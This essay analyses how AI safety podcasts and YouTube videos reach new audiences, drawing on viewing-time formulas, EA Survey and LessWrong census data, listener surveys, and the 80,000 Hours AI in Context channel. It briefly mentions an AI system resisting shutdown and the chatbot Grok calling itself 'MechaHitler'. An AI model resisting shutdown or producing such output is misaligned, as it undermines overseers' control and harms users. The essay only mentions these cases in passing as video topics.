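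Another commenter preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would certainly take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. The short introduction would produce 200 million minutes of viewing, while 5 million people watching for an hour would produce 300 million. He therefore needs up to one and a half times as many long-video minutes before he is confident they are worth more, and his formula doesn't adjust for this. He acknowledged that value rises a little more slowly than viewing time, but thought the simple version was close enough.

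How much a formula should reward long viewing depends on what the show is for. A person who has never heard why an AI system might resist being shut down learns most from the first few minutes of explanation. A civil servant drafting a rule may need the whole two hours, including details that a short video would leave out. Many people come across videos through recommendations, so one commenter went too far in arguing that anyone who watches a 30-minute video about AI safety is already convinced and just wants to keep up. But if the claim is even partly true, a formula that rewards long viewing will give its highest scores to shows for people who already agree.

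### Paid promotion

Some of the views that AI safety podcasts get come from advertising. Trazzi wrote that a couple of the podcasts on Abramovitch's list had paid to promote their episodes, and that one sign of this is an unusually low number of likes. An episode with 20,000 views and only 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than a video of that size would normally get. He didn't object to advertising itself, but argued that if the people who see the adverts don't like or share the episode, its score mostly measures the price of an advert.

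Abramovitch saw no problem with paid promotion, because the calculation counts advertising as a cost. He gave The Cognitive Revolution as an example of a show that pays to boost its videos, and thought some viewers might see an episode they would otherwise have missed.

His defence works only if the viewing time is real. He estimates that promotion on YouTube costs about three cents per view and that the viewer stays for about 15 seconds, which comes to about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. A script that credits every view with a third of the video's length would count the same view of a two-hour interview as 40 minutes. That gives about 1,300 minutes per dollar, around 160 times the true amount. This error should not have affected The Cognitive Revolution, because Labenz had sent in his YouTube data, but it would have affected a promoted podcast whose makers sent none.

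One commenter would have been shocked if adverts reached viewers as good as those who choose a video themselves. A second agreed, but added that adverts might be better for introducing more people to the basic ideas of AI safety. Both can be right, because people who seek out a podcast on AI risk are likely to be interested already, while an advert can reach someone who would never have searched for one.

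80,000 Hours has tried advertising on a much larger scale, mostly for the organisation as a whole rather than for single episodes. It spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and on sponsoring YouTube creators. By its own account, its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and its newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 in 2022 to 563,000 in 2024. In spring 2025 it analysed the results, concluded that the adverts weren't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to about $1 million. The *Half-year update* gives the cut as the main reason newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell in 2025.

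80,000 Hours defines a promising user as someone who might move into an important job, so this result doesn't prove that advertising can't win over outsiders. An accountant in Ohio who sees an advert, reads an article, begins to worry about AI and mentions it to her senator's office would probably count as a poor return. The people who cost the least to turn into promising users may well be those who were already close to the field.

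### Whose attention counts

The same problem is central to the QAVM. Abramovitch gave Robert Miles an audience weight of 12, the highest he mentions for any channel, and gave technical podcasts such as The Cognitive Revolution about 6. Rational Animations, which makes cartoons for a broad audience, got 4. A weight of 12 means one viewer counts as much as twelve people chosen at random from the world's population, so a channel with a much smaller audience can outscore a popular one.

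Abramovitch arrived at the weight for Miles by asking about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Four were contacts in the field. Abramovitch met the rest at Mox, an event space in San Francisco, and at a regular social gathering called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi suspected the reasoning was circular, because Abramovitch had asked people he considered valuable whom they watched, and then concluded that whoever watched Miles must be valuable.

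Abramovitch roughly equated quality with "the people we care most about reaching", and gave particular importance to those who could go into technical AI safety work. He and Chen had considered using income instead, which would give the average American a weight of about 7, but they cared more about a poor computer science student at MIT than about a property developer in Miami. Drew Spartz, who makes the channel AI Species, suggested using the price advertisers pay to reach an audience. The evaluator would then not have to judge quality, but advertisers pay more for viewers with money to spend or rare skills, and have no reason to care whether those viewers have heard of existential risk.

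It is reasonable to value likely recruits. If AI safety is short of researchers, a video that produces three of them may be worth more than one that mildly worries a million people. Some likely recruits also start out unconvinced. Many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, a general channel about computing, and some had presumably never thought about the dangers of AI.

The weight can still be higher for a show whose audience already agrees. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Abramovitch's overall score of 0.2 for The Inside View on YouTube was unreasonably low, because the channel was so niche that many of its viewers would already be interested in AI safety. Trazzi agreed, and put his own channel at 2.7, more than 13 times as high. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the show reached outsiders would have lowered the score because of that prior interest.

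Adding a factor for the share of viewers who weren't already convinced could fix this. Suppose one podcast has an audience weight of 12 but only 10% of its viewers are new to the argument, and another has a weight of 2 and 80% newcomers. On the original formula, a minute of the first podcast is worth six times as much. With the extra factor, the first scores 1.2 and the second 1.6. The factor would be hard to apply, though, because nobody knows the real percentages.

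Dickens had raised the same concern when he asked how much of the viewing was "preaching to the converted". He suggested using unusually popular videos to estimate this. If a channel normally gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, most of the extra 90,000 probably came from new people. YouTube also shows creators how many views come from subscribers, so an evaluator could count those views for less. Abramovitch replied that even viewers who already agree often need one to three years of contact with the ideas before they change careers, so repeated viewing by the same people has some value.

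Dickens's method would improve on raw totals, and any host could apply it in an afternoon. But a viewer who is new to a channel may already be worried about AI, as Mikey Posada was, and the method would count a skeptic who subscribed to argue in the comments as already convinced. Another commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents.

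In its 2025 job advert, 80,000 Hours sought someone to study who engages with its episodes and what those people don't yet know. Podcast makers could ask new subscribers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and where they would rank it among the world's problems. The answers would reveal more about what people believed before listening than any of the published totals do. Keen listeners would be the most likely to answer, so the survey would probably overstate how many were already convinced.

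## Where people in the community first heard the ideas

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has run the EA Survey since 2014. It asks people how they came to the effective altruism (EA) community, though the questions are about EA rather than AI. One question asks about first contact, meaning where a person first heard of EA. Respondents pick one answer from a list that includes a personal contact, a podcast, 80,000 Hours, and a book, article or blog post. Another question asks what was important for getting involved, and respondents can tick as many answers as they like. In 2024 they ticked 3.7 on average.

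Suppose a student hears about EA from her flatmate, forgets it for a year, and then becomes absorbed in The 80,000 Hours Podcast. She would name her flatmate when asked where she first heard of EA, and the podcast only when asked about getting involved. A show could therefore influence the community greatly while introducing hardly anyone to EA.

EA is only a partial stand-in for AI safety. Many of its members care most about global poverty or farm animals, and plenty of people who work on AI safety have never belonged to it. A respondent may also have heard that AI could be dangerous years before or after hearing of EA.

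### First contact through podcasts

In 2024, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Podcasts were less common, named by 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women.

Most people who first heard of EA through a podcast heard of it on a show that wasn't mainly about AI. Of these 136 people, 69 (50.7%) named Making Sense, Sam Harris's general-interest show. Another 12 (8.8%) named The Tim Ferriss Show, 10 (7.4%) named Rationally Speaking and 7 (5.1%) named The Ezra Klein Show. Rationally Speaking, Julia Galef's show about clear thinking, was closer to the community than the other three, but AI wasn't its main subject either. A further 18 people didn't name a show, which leaves 20 for all other podcasts, including any about AI safety.

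Making Sense has a far larger audience than any AI safety podcast, so it could produce more first contacts even if each of its listeners was much less likely to join. Because the survey only shows where members came from, it can't be used to judge which show is best at recruiting them.

Podcasts were especially important in 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, they were the first contact for 15.2% of people who became involved that year, and 59% of these cases were attributed to Harris based on the comments. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, reported that podcasts were the first contact for only 3% of people who became involved before 2017.

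The jump probably came from episodes about charitable giving and had little to do with AI. In 2020 Harris interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, and publicly took the pledge of Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities. A commenter from Giving What We Can, replying to Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, credited much of the increase to an episode about a similar pledge by Harris's company. Someone who joined because of that episode was new to EA, but may have heard about malaria nets without hearing about AI.

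Podcasts were still gaining ground in 2022, but by 2024 they were less common among the newest members than among people who had become involved between 2015 and 2022. Over the same period 80,000 Hours kept growing as a first contact, and reached 24.6% in the newest group. A simple explanation for the fall in podcasts is that Harris's pledge happened only once. Podcast recruits leaving the community faster than others would not explain it. The survey includes only people who stayed, and members who joined in 2020 have had longer to leave than those who joined in 2024, so faster departures would have reduced podcasts' share more in the older groups than in the newest one.

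Harris's own share seems to have fallen too, from 62.6% of podcast first contacts in 2022 to 50.7% in 2024. Much of that drop may be due to how the survey team counted. The 2022 figure comes from a count of named podcasts, while the 2024 figure includes people who didn't name a show. Without them, Harris's 2024 share would be 58%.

A general-interest podcast can also bring in people who have never heard of EA but otherwise closely resemble its existing members. In 2024, podcasts were the first contact for 8.6% of White respondents and 2.9% of others. Of the people who came through Harris in the 2022 survey, 87% were men and 86% were White, and their average age was 31.

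Personal contacts matter more than any podcast. In 2024, 17.9% of respondents chose a personal contact, and some who chose another source had first been sent to it by a friend. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which more broadly counted cases where someone the respondent knew was part of the story, the figure was 36% (79 of 217). This fits Lerner's worry that The 80,000 Hours Podcast would lose newcomers once its fans stopped recommending it.

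### First contacts counted under 80,000 Hours

The survey lists "80,000 Hours" and "podcast" as separate answers, which is a serious flaw for judging AI safety podcasts. Someone who discovered EA through The 80,000 Hours Podcast could reasonably choose either, so the podcast total leaves out some of the people who first heard of EA through that show.

After a reader of the 2022 results asked which podcasts people had come through, the survey team went through the written comments and added everyone who had ticked 80,000 Hours but mentioned its podcast. With these people included, Harris still had 62.6% of the total.

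The team's breakdown of Harris's recruits adds up to about 145 people. If that is 62.6% of everyone recruited through podcasts, the total was about 232, and all other podcasts accounted for about 87. Harris would still have been well ahead if all 87 had come through The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

The recount can't have found everyone, because some people ticked 80,000 Hours without saying which part of it they meant. But the 2022 survey had only a little over 3,500 respondents, and 13.5% of those who answered the question named 80,000 Hours, which is roughly 470 people at most. The podcast would have needed about three in ten of them to draw level with Harris. That seems unlikely, because the comments most often described searching online for something like "ethical careers" and finding the organisation's website.

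Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey supports the same conclusion. The organization's staff read each respondent's account of how they first encountered EA or related ideas and sorted the accounts by source. Every first contact they attributed to 80,000 Hours came through the website. Four people said they found it through Google and two through a friend, while many others didn't say or couldn't remember.

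80,000 Hours' share may be too high, because the organisation also tells its audience about the EA Survey and referred 18.5% of respondents in 2024. When Rethink Priorities left those people out, the share who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. In 2020, the same test lowered the share from 12.8% to about 8%.

Removing everyone whom 80,000 Hours referred to the survey goes too far, as Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2020. People who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are more likely to be on its mailing list and therefore to hear about the survey from it, but that doesn't make their answers false. In 2024 the right figure was probably between 11.5% and 15.8%.

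The share for the blog Astral Codex Ten fell proportionally even more, from 8.4% to 4.6%, when the team left out people the blog had referred to the survey. By contrast, the survey probably undercounts people who came through Making Sense, because someone who heard Harris talk about charity, set up a monthly donation and never looked at an EA website would have had little chance of seeing it.

### The people who never answer

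Listeners who found an episode about AI unconvincing or annoying, or who were moderately interested and then forgot about it, have no reason to fill in a survey for people in the movement. The EA Survey therefore counts the 69 people who came through Making Sense and stayed, but not those who heard the same episodes and were put off.

The problem is greater in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, because it was by invitation only. The funder mostly invited people its staff or advisers already expected to do unusually valuable work on the long-term future. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, called them primarily data about success stories, with very little on people who had started towards such work and turned away, or who could have started but didn't.

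Only about 2% of the successful people Open Philanthropy surveyed had first heard the ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey. Open Philanthropy's explanation was that its advisers had to know the people they recommended, so the survey missed most recent arrivals. This explains the gap better than the idea that podcasts attract casual members rather than serious ones. Half of the respondents had first heard the ideas by about 2015, two years before The 80,000 Hours Podcast began and five years before Harris took his pledge.

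Later evidence also counts against the idea that podcast recruits are less committed. Of the 2022 survey respondents who came to EA through Harris, 79 were highly engaged and 66 were less engaged. The survey only covers people who stayed long enough to answer it, so it can't measure what share of all podcast recruits became committed.

### Later influence

Podcasts look much more important in the answers about getting involved. In 2024, 22.4% of men and 18.3% of women said a podcast was important for getting involved. That is about three times the share of men, and four times the share of women, who first heard of EA through one. For 80,000 Hours as a whole, 59.2% said it was important for getting involved, while 15.8% first heard of EA through it. The numbers for getting involved are higher partly because people could tick several answers, but they also show that many people who first heard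 of EA elsewhere later found a podcast useful.

In the survey, 22.8% of highly engaged respondents called a podcast important for getting involved, compared with 16.5% of less engaged respondents. The survey counts people as highly engaged if they consider EA often, or rely on it heavily, when they make decisions about careers or donations.

The gap probably doesn't mean that podcasts are unusually good at producing commitment, because highly engaged people ticked nearly everything more often. They were 1.4 times as likely as less engaged people to tick podcasts, but about twice as likely to tick a book or an EA group and more than twice as likely to tick personal contact with other members. The definitions also affect the comparison, because Rethink Priorities counts moderate engagement in the less engaged group and gives subscribing to The 80,000 Hours Podcast as an example of it.

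Another question in the 2024 survey, about what had most improved respondents' ability to do good in the past 12 months, counted the podcast separately from the rest of 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours Podcast was named by 15.3% of men and 10% of women, which 80,000 Hours described as similar to the result for EA Global, the movement's main series of conferences. EA Global was named by 23.6% of highly engaged respondents and 2.2% of the rest, while the podcast's results did not differ as markedly between the two groups. The podcast therefore seems to be useful to people on the edge of the movement as well as those at its centre.

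Open Philanthropy studied influence in more depth in 2020. It first asked people to think back to their teenage years and list whatever had increased the good they expected to do, then choose up to four of the most important factors. After that, it showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and places for discussion, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy explained that the open question could pick up influences nobody would have thought to put on a list; some people, for example, credited their mothers.

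80,000 Hours reports that it was the second most influential item on the list and fourth among the factors people named themselves. Neither result separates the podcast from the website or the career advice.

The best evidence on the podcast itself comes from Open Philanthropy's next survey, in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay from the funder, describes the respondents as a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or were relatively likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising early-career people. The funder wanted to know what had influenced their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants.

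Among survey respondents whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. The figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which was arguing for expanding the show. The share of all respondents was lower; if 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced half of them, for example, the podcast would have been important for 22.5% of the total.

Even so, it is strong evidence against Lerner's claim that nobody would start working on AI because of the podcast, at least for the years when the show covered many subjects. It is weaker evidence about the show today.

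Earlier analyses of the EA Survey found that about 60% of longtermists, who give priority to the long-term future and often to AI, had previously put a different cause first. Someone might hear Harris discuss charity in 2020, subscribe to The 80,000 Hours Podcast for an interview about vaccines, and be convinced by that show two years later that AI matters more. The survey would still record Making Sense as their first contact.

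Even if few people first heard the ideas through AI safety podcasts, the podcasts may still reach people who aren't convinced, because someone can know about EA or AI risk for years without giving AI high priority. The figures on later influence don't show whether this happens, because they combine several kinds of help. A researcher who had worried about AI since school and found a job through an episode would count as influenced, just like someone who changed her mind.

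### What people entering the field found useful

In June and July 2022, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, surveyed people on how useful they found 24 resources on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The resources included books, courses, newsletters and three podcasts. Filan had other people promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't realise he was behind it and rate his show too generously.

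Respondents selected the resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They also rated how likely they would be to recommend each one, from 0 (below 20%) to 4 (above 80%). The survey got 139 responses with information about the respondent, but only 99 with usable ratings, partly because pressing the "back" button corrupted the data. Of the 139, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 already had paid jobs in technical alignment research.

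| | The 80,000 Hours Podcast | AXRP |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, all respondents | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Usefulness, people trying to enter the field | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Usefulness, paid researchers | 2.5 or less | 2.8 |
| Paid researchers would recommend it to a newcomer | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Paid researchers would recommend it to a colleague | 2.4 or less | 3.3 |

The two shows had the same average rating for usefulness but very different reach. Filan also added up each resource's ratings, and The 80,000 Hours Podcast had the highest total of the 24 resources, at 167, just ahead of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AXRP had 59. Dividing these totals by the averages suggests that about 64 people had spent half an hour or more with The 80,000 Hours Podcast, and about 23 with AXRP. The Future of Life Institute Podcast, also on the list, wasn't in the top group on either measure.

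Paid researchers would recommend the two shows to different people. For a colleague, they ranked AXRP second only to conversations with other researchers, but few would recommend it to a beginner. For beginners they preferred an introductory course, Robert Miles's videos, the book *The Alignment Problem* and The 80,000 Hours Podcast. Filan was a little disappointed, because he had hoped AXRP would help people explore areas of research they hadn't read much about.

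Only about eight paid researchers rated AXRP, so the exact numbers mean little. The gap between 3.3 for colleagues and 1.9 for newcomers is probably too large to be chance, though, and it fits Filan's stated purpose for the show. A "newcomer" in this survey was someone trying to move into an alignment career, who may know little about the research but has already decided that the problem deserves years of work. Filan's results therefore show that The 80,000 Hours Podcast helps people who are new to the field, but they provide almost no evidence about people who are new to the idea.

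Podcast hosts sometimes survey their listeners too, but usually for practical reasons. In 2023 Filan asked AXRP's listeners to fill in a short form with three required questions, to learn where they were in their careers and how the show could serve them better. Answers about careers could show how many listeners already worked in the field, but not whether a student was a skeptic or had planned to work on AI safety for years.

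In June 2024, Dwarkesh Patel ran a larger survey of listeners to his interview podcast, which often covers AI. The form asked about income, industry and the size of the budget listeners controlled at work (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2024). Patel said he wanted to know more about his audience and needed the information for potential sponsors.

### Routes into AI safety itself

The LessWrong census is more relevant to AI safety than the EA Survey. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning where people have discussed the dangers of AI since its early days. Its 2024 census had 279 respondents, of whom 260 said how they had found the site. The most common route, taken by 57 people, was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and was among the first to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. Another 45 came through links from the blog Astral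 Codex Ten or its predecessor, and 33 through friends.

Podcasts weren't a separate category, so anyone who came through one would presumably be among the 43 people under "other". The pattern was similar among the 42 people who had joined in the past year, of whom 24 came through a blog or the Harry Potter story and ten were under "other".

This is weak evidence against podcasts, because LessWrong consists of long written posts and attracts people who like to read. Someone who prefers to listen could become very worried about AI and never open an account there. The census also had half as many respondents as in 2023, and its organiser had done less to promote it. The next one, the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), stayed open into January 2026, but its results don't seem to be public.

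Training programmes meet many people as they enter the field. One of the largest is MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced AI safety researchers. In late 2025 it surveyed its former fellows and got 123 replies. They most often credited the programme with improving their research skills, strengthening their CVs and giving them professional connections (MATS, 2026). These answers cover only what happened after fellows joined, and MATS warns that successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

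MATS could learn more by asking its applicants where they first heard that AI might be dangerous. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, more than 20 times as many as gave usable ratings in Filan's survey. They had to describe their background and motivation, so one extra question would take them little time. The answers would also cover people who didn't get in, though still nobody who had heard the argument and rejected it.

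*AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide to careers that help the field grow, says projects like the organisation's podcast, its video channel AI in Context and the scenario *AI 2027* are "often someone's first introduction to the topic". That may well be true of these projects taken together, but the surveys up to 2024 offer little evidence that it is true of the podcast.

But those surveys came too early to test the claim that YouTube brings in newcomers. The 2024 EA Survey opened that December, just before the podcast's YouTube audience began to grow quickly. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women in the survey had first heard of EA through a video other than a TED talk. Future surveys may still understate the effect, because someone who discovers the podcast on YouTube could tick "video", "podcast" or "80,000 Hours". A large increase could therefore be spread over all three.

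## Reaching outsiders through general-interest shows and recommended video

In the 2024 EA Survey, half of the people who found effective altruism through a podcast found it through Making Sense, which isn't about AI safety. People who never search for AI safety can come across it when a guest who is worried about AI appears on a show like that, or when a platform like YouTube recommends a video about it. Some individual interviews and videos like these each drew millions of views in 2025.

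### Guests on large shows

In June 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, spent an hour and a half on Steven Bartlett's interview show, The Diary of a CEO. In the episode notes, the show promised to explain why there was "a real 20% chance" of human extinction (The Diary Of A CEO, *Godfather of AI*, 2025). By late August, the interview had 9.21 million views on the show's YouTube channel, which had 12 million subscribers (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025).

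If viewers watched 12% on average, as Trazzi's viewers did, they spent about 1.7 million hours on this one interview. Even if they watched for only three minutes on average, they spent more time on it in total than all listeners spent on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2024.

In November Bartlett interviewed Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris said AI would automate most mental work within two years and urged the public to protest. The episode drew about 4 million views on YouTube. Fortune (2026) was still reporting on it in February, so some of what Harris said also reached business-news readers who had never seen the interview.

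Bartlett has written that millions of people listened to Hinton and other AI safety experts on his show, and that this showed him how concerned and curious the public was. That kind of response gives a host good reason to invite more such guests. It's less clear how many viewers were new to the idea. Anyone who clicks on an interview titled "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" presumably has some interest in the subject, and YouTube may have shown it mostly to people who had watched similar videos.

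Still, the potential audience is far larger than that of any AI safety podcast. In a survey of more than 5,000 Americans, Sounds Profitable (2025) found that The Joe Rogan Experience was the favourite show of 11% of adults who had ever tried a podcast, seven points ahead of the next show. Each percentage point represents about two million people, so more than 20 million like Rogan's show best. If all of The 80,000 Hours Podcast's subscribers in 2024 had been Americans who liked it best, only two or three people in a survey of that size would have named it.

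The survey measures preference, and many people listen to shows that aren't their favourite. Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q2 2026* (2026) is a better guide to how many people actually listen. The Diary of a CEO entered the top 20 for the first time that quarter, when its guests included Vice President JD Vance and Ivanka Trump. A listener who subscribed to hear Vance could then find Hinton among the older episodes. Lerner had hoped people would discover AI the same way through The 80,000 Hours Podcast, when it still made episodes about vaccines.

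Safety advocates went on several other large shows in 2026. VoiceRank's *AI Safety*, a page on a podcast index, lists Chris Williamson's interview with Harris on 2 April and Roman Yampolskiy's appearance on Triggernometry, a British show about politics and culture, on 15 April. On 1 June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, appeared on The Rest Is Politics: Leading, an interview show co-hosted by the former Conservative minister Rory Stewart. Later that month, Clark appeared on a podcast from the libertarian magazine Reason (*Anthropic co-founder*, 2026).

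The variety of these shows may matter as much as the size of their audiences. Libertarians and conservatives are among the hardest people for AI safety podcasts to reach, and they are more likely to hear Clark on Reason's podcast than on one made by effective altruists. But Clark also helps run a company that sells AI, so an ethics researcher who thinks talk of extinction makes AI products sound powerful could see the same interview as an advert.

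VoiceRank lists only 15 episodes about AI safety from March 2023 to August 2026, and Yampolskiy was a guest on four of them, each on a different show. The index is clearly incomplete, since it lists one episode of The Diary of a CEO and Bartlett released at least two in 2025 alone. If the pattern holds more widely, general audiences are hearing the case for AI risk from a small number of people. Yampolskiy is far more pessimistic than many researchers in the field, and a listener who finds him implausible may never hear a more moderate case.

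### AI in Context

80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel about AI and its risks, in July 2025. Chana Messinger runs the programme and Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents its videos. The first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, tells the story of the *AI 2027* scenario in 34 minutes.

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but according to 80,000 Hours, the video got nearly two million in its first week. By December it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, and early in 2026 it passed 10 million views. In five months, people spent 3.7 times as long watching the video as they spent on The 80,000 Hours Podcast in all of 2024. Even at its faster pace in mid-2025, the podcast would have needed two and a half years to reach the same total.

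Most viewers probably did not already know 80,000 Hours. The organisation promoted the video to the roughly 500,000 people on its newsletter list, but even if each of them had watched it once, they would have accounted for less than 6% of the views. Only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube, and the channel was new and had few subscribers at first, so most views must have come from YouTube's recommendations. People also became more likely to click on the video over time, which the team took as a sign that viewers reached through recommendations liked it even more than the first viewers, many of whom had come from the newsletter.

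Some of these strangers were skeptics. They complained in the comments that the video was alarmist or too speculative, or that language models only make predictions and could never become superintelligent. The response was mostly friendly, and 97.3% of the people who rated the video liked it. That figure is weak evidence of persuasion, because only about one view in 25 produced a like and bored viewers usually leave without rating a video.

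Simply putting a podcast on YouTube is unlikely to produce the same result. The team spent nine weeks and about $160,000 on the video, including staff time, and hired a professional film crew. *AI 2027* is also an unusually popular subject. The BBC World Service had one of its biggest successes with a video about it, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan got eight times her usual audience. AI in Context's second video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more but had 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours by December. It had been out three months less, but the team said views of both had tailed off by then. Before the second video's release, Messinger had warned that viewing figures would probably fall after such a large first success.

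Getting YouTube to recommend a video also takes work after it comes out. The team makes dozens of thumbnails, the small pictures people see before they click, and tests them against each other for about six hours at a time. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* estimates that two-thirds of the winning designs were made after launch. A recommendation from Hank Green, a very popular science presenter, had no visible effect on views of the second video, although many people said they had subscribed because of him. YouTube's recommendations seem to have mattered much more for this channel than a celebrity's endorsement.

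Many people who saw the *AI 2027* video may have heard that AI could cause a catastrophe without learning much about why researchers expect one. Matt Reardon objected that the video didn't make an argument. The team later came to a similar view of its first two videos, and felt it hadn't stated its central message directly. Its third video therefore made a full case that people could lose control of AI, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One commenter on the EA Forum thought the third video might be too technical for a general audience.

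### The value of an hour of video

The video team estimated that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. It reasoned that YouTube viewers are much less likely to belong to the organisation's target audience, and are probably less engaged because watching a video is more passive than reading an article. But it also considered that most viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours by themselves, whereas many readers of the website would have come across its ideas anyway.

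The two ends of the range lead to very different conclusions about the *AI 2027* video. People spent 157,239 hours on the website in 2024. The video cost about 11 cents per hour watched.

| Value of a video hour, in website hours | Video's total, in website hours | Compared with the website in 2024 | Cost per equivalent website hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 467,000 | 3 years | $0.33 |
| 1/30 | 46,700 | 4 months | $3.30 |
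| 1/300 | 4,700 | 11 days | $33 |

Even $33 an hour was towards the cheap end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile for its programmes. The estimate supports making more videos by the organisation's own standards, but it doesn't show whether they are better than podcast interviews, because the team didn't give a value for an hour of listening. If an hour of video is worth less than about a quarter as much as an hour of the podcast, the podcast's total listening in 2024 was worth more than the video's 1.4 million hours of viewing.

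Part of this discount should be dropped when the goal is to reach outsiders, because it is then an advantage that viewers differ from the organisation's usual audience. The lower engagement is a problem either way. Viewers watched an average of 29% of the video, or about ten minutes. It brought in about 197,000 subscribers, more than The 80,000 Hours Podcast had gathered in eight years, but that was roughly two for every 100 views. If changing someone's mind takes repeated contact, as Trazzi thinks, ten minutes may not achieve much for the majority who didn't subscribe.

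A commenter from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it measured this. Messinger replied that the team hadn't settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having", and called this its biggest open question. She had said in an earlier comment that the team was first checking whether it could make good videos and wasn't yet concentrating on reaching the right audience. A short survey of viewers before and a month after watching would reveal much more about the videos' impact than a higher view count.

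### Paying for attention

80,000 Hours has also paid to reach people who weren't looking for it. *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, an early account of this work, describes adverts aimed mostly at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities. The organisation also advertised its podcast and sponsored YouTube channels, newsletters and other podcasts. Sponsorships were its largest source of growth, and one brought in around 18,000 new subscribers. Eighteen months after one set of social media adverts, 70 people who had discovered 80,000 Hours through them said it had changed their career plans in some way.

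Those 70 people are evidence that adverts can do more than produce clicks. They were new to the organisation, though not necessarily to AI risk, and "in some way" covers anything from a new career to a slightly different choice of course. Because the adverts were narrowly targeted, they were also not a good test of whether paid advertising can persuade the general public.

80,000 Hours cut its spending on adverts and sponsorships in 2025 because they weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough, but the cut doesn't seem to have lasted. When it advertised for a marketer in 80,000 Hours' *[Closed] Open position* (2026) in May 2026, the marketing team had a budget of around $2 million a year, close to its average before the cut, and aimed to grow quickly. It was sponsoring two very large science channels, Kurzgesagt and Veritasium, and some of the work was tied to a new book. These sponsorships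 reach people who came for a science video, but the organisation still describes the audience it most wants as "niche and unusual".

Adverts also produce much less viewing time per dollar than a successful video. Abramovitch's figures for promotion on YouTube imply about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar. The *AI 2027* video got about 525 minutes per dollar and the Grok video about 144, including production costs. The comparison is biased towards videos because these two were hits, and a flop could easily do worse than advertising. But it suggests that an organisation with a video people want to watch can reach far more strangers through recommendations than by paying for each view.

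### Whether small shows feed larger ones

A podcast with a small audience might still influence outsiders who never hear it. A researcher could use an AXRP interview to practise explaining her work, learn which parts confuse people, and later give a better interview on a much larger show. The larger show's producer might have discovered her through AXRP, or its host might have borrowed questions from Filan. If this happens often, audience figures greatly understate the influence of smaller shows.

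There is some evidence that ideas from the AI safety community reach mass audiences. *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026 with over 2 billion views in total. Language models sorted the videos by topic and by whether they embraced or resisted AI. Weighted by views, existential risk accounted for 8% of the videos resisting AI, compared with 22% for the theft of creative work and 19% for deepfakes and misinformation. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk showed Hinton and other well-known figures giving their opinions, or summarised such people's views.

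The argument that AI poses an existential risk doesn't come up very often on social media, and when it does, it often comes from the safety community. Videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one. If views were split the same way, videos about existential risk received only about 2% of the total. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the search used keywords for positive or negative opinions of AI and may have missed neutral explanations.

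The evidence that podcasts help spread the ideas is much weaker. Hinton was famous long before most AI safety podcasts existed, and Clark would probably get invitations without them because he co-founded Anthropic. Yampolskiy is a more promising example, because he is less famous and has been on many shows. But his appearances in VoiceRank's index are all on fairly large shows, so they are equally consistent with one big interview leading to another.

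AI in Context has closer links to smaller shows. For the video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Floyd interviewed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Soares and a member of Congress, and the team thanked Rob Wiblin for his help. Messinger and Floyd have also appeared on Computerphile. These examples show that people who make podcasts and people who make popular videos know and help one another, but the videos might have been just as good and as popular without the podcasts. The *AI 2027* video, for instance, could draw directly on the published scenario, even though Trazzi first heard about it in a podcast interview.

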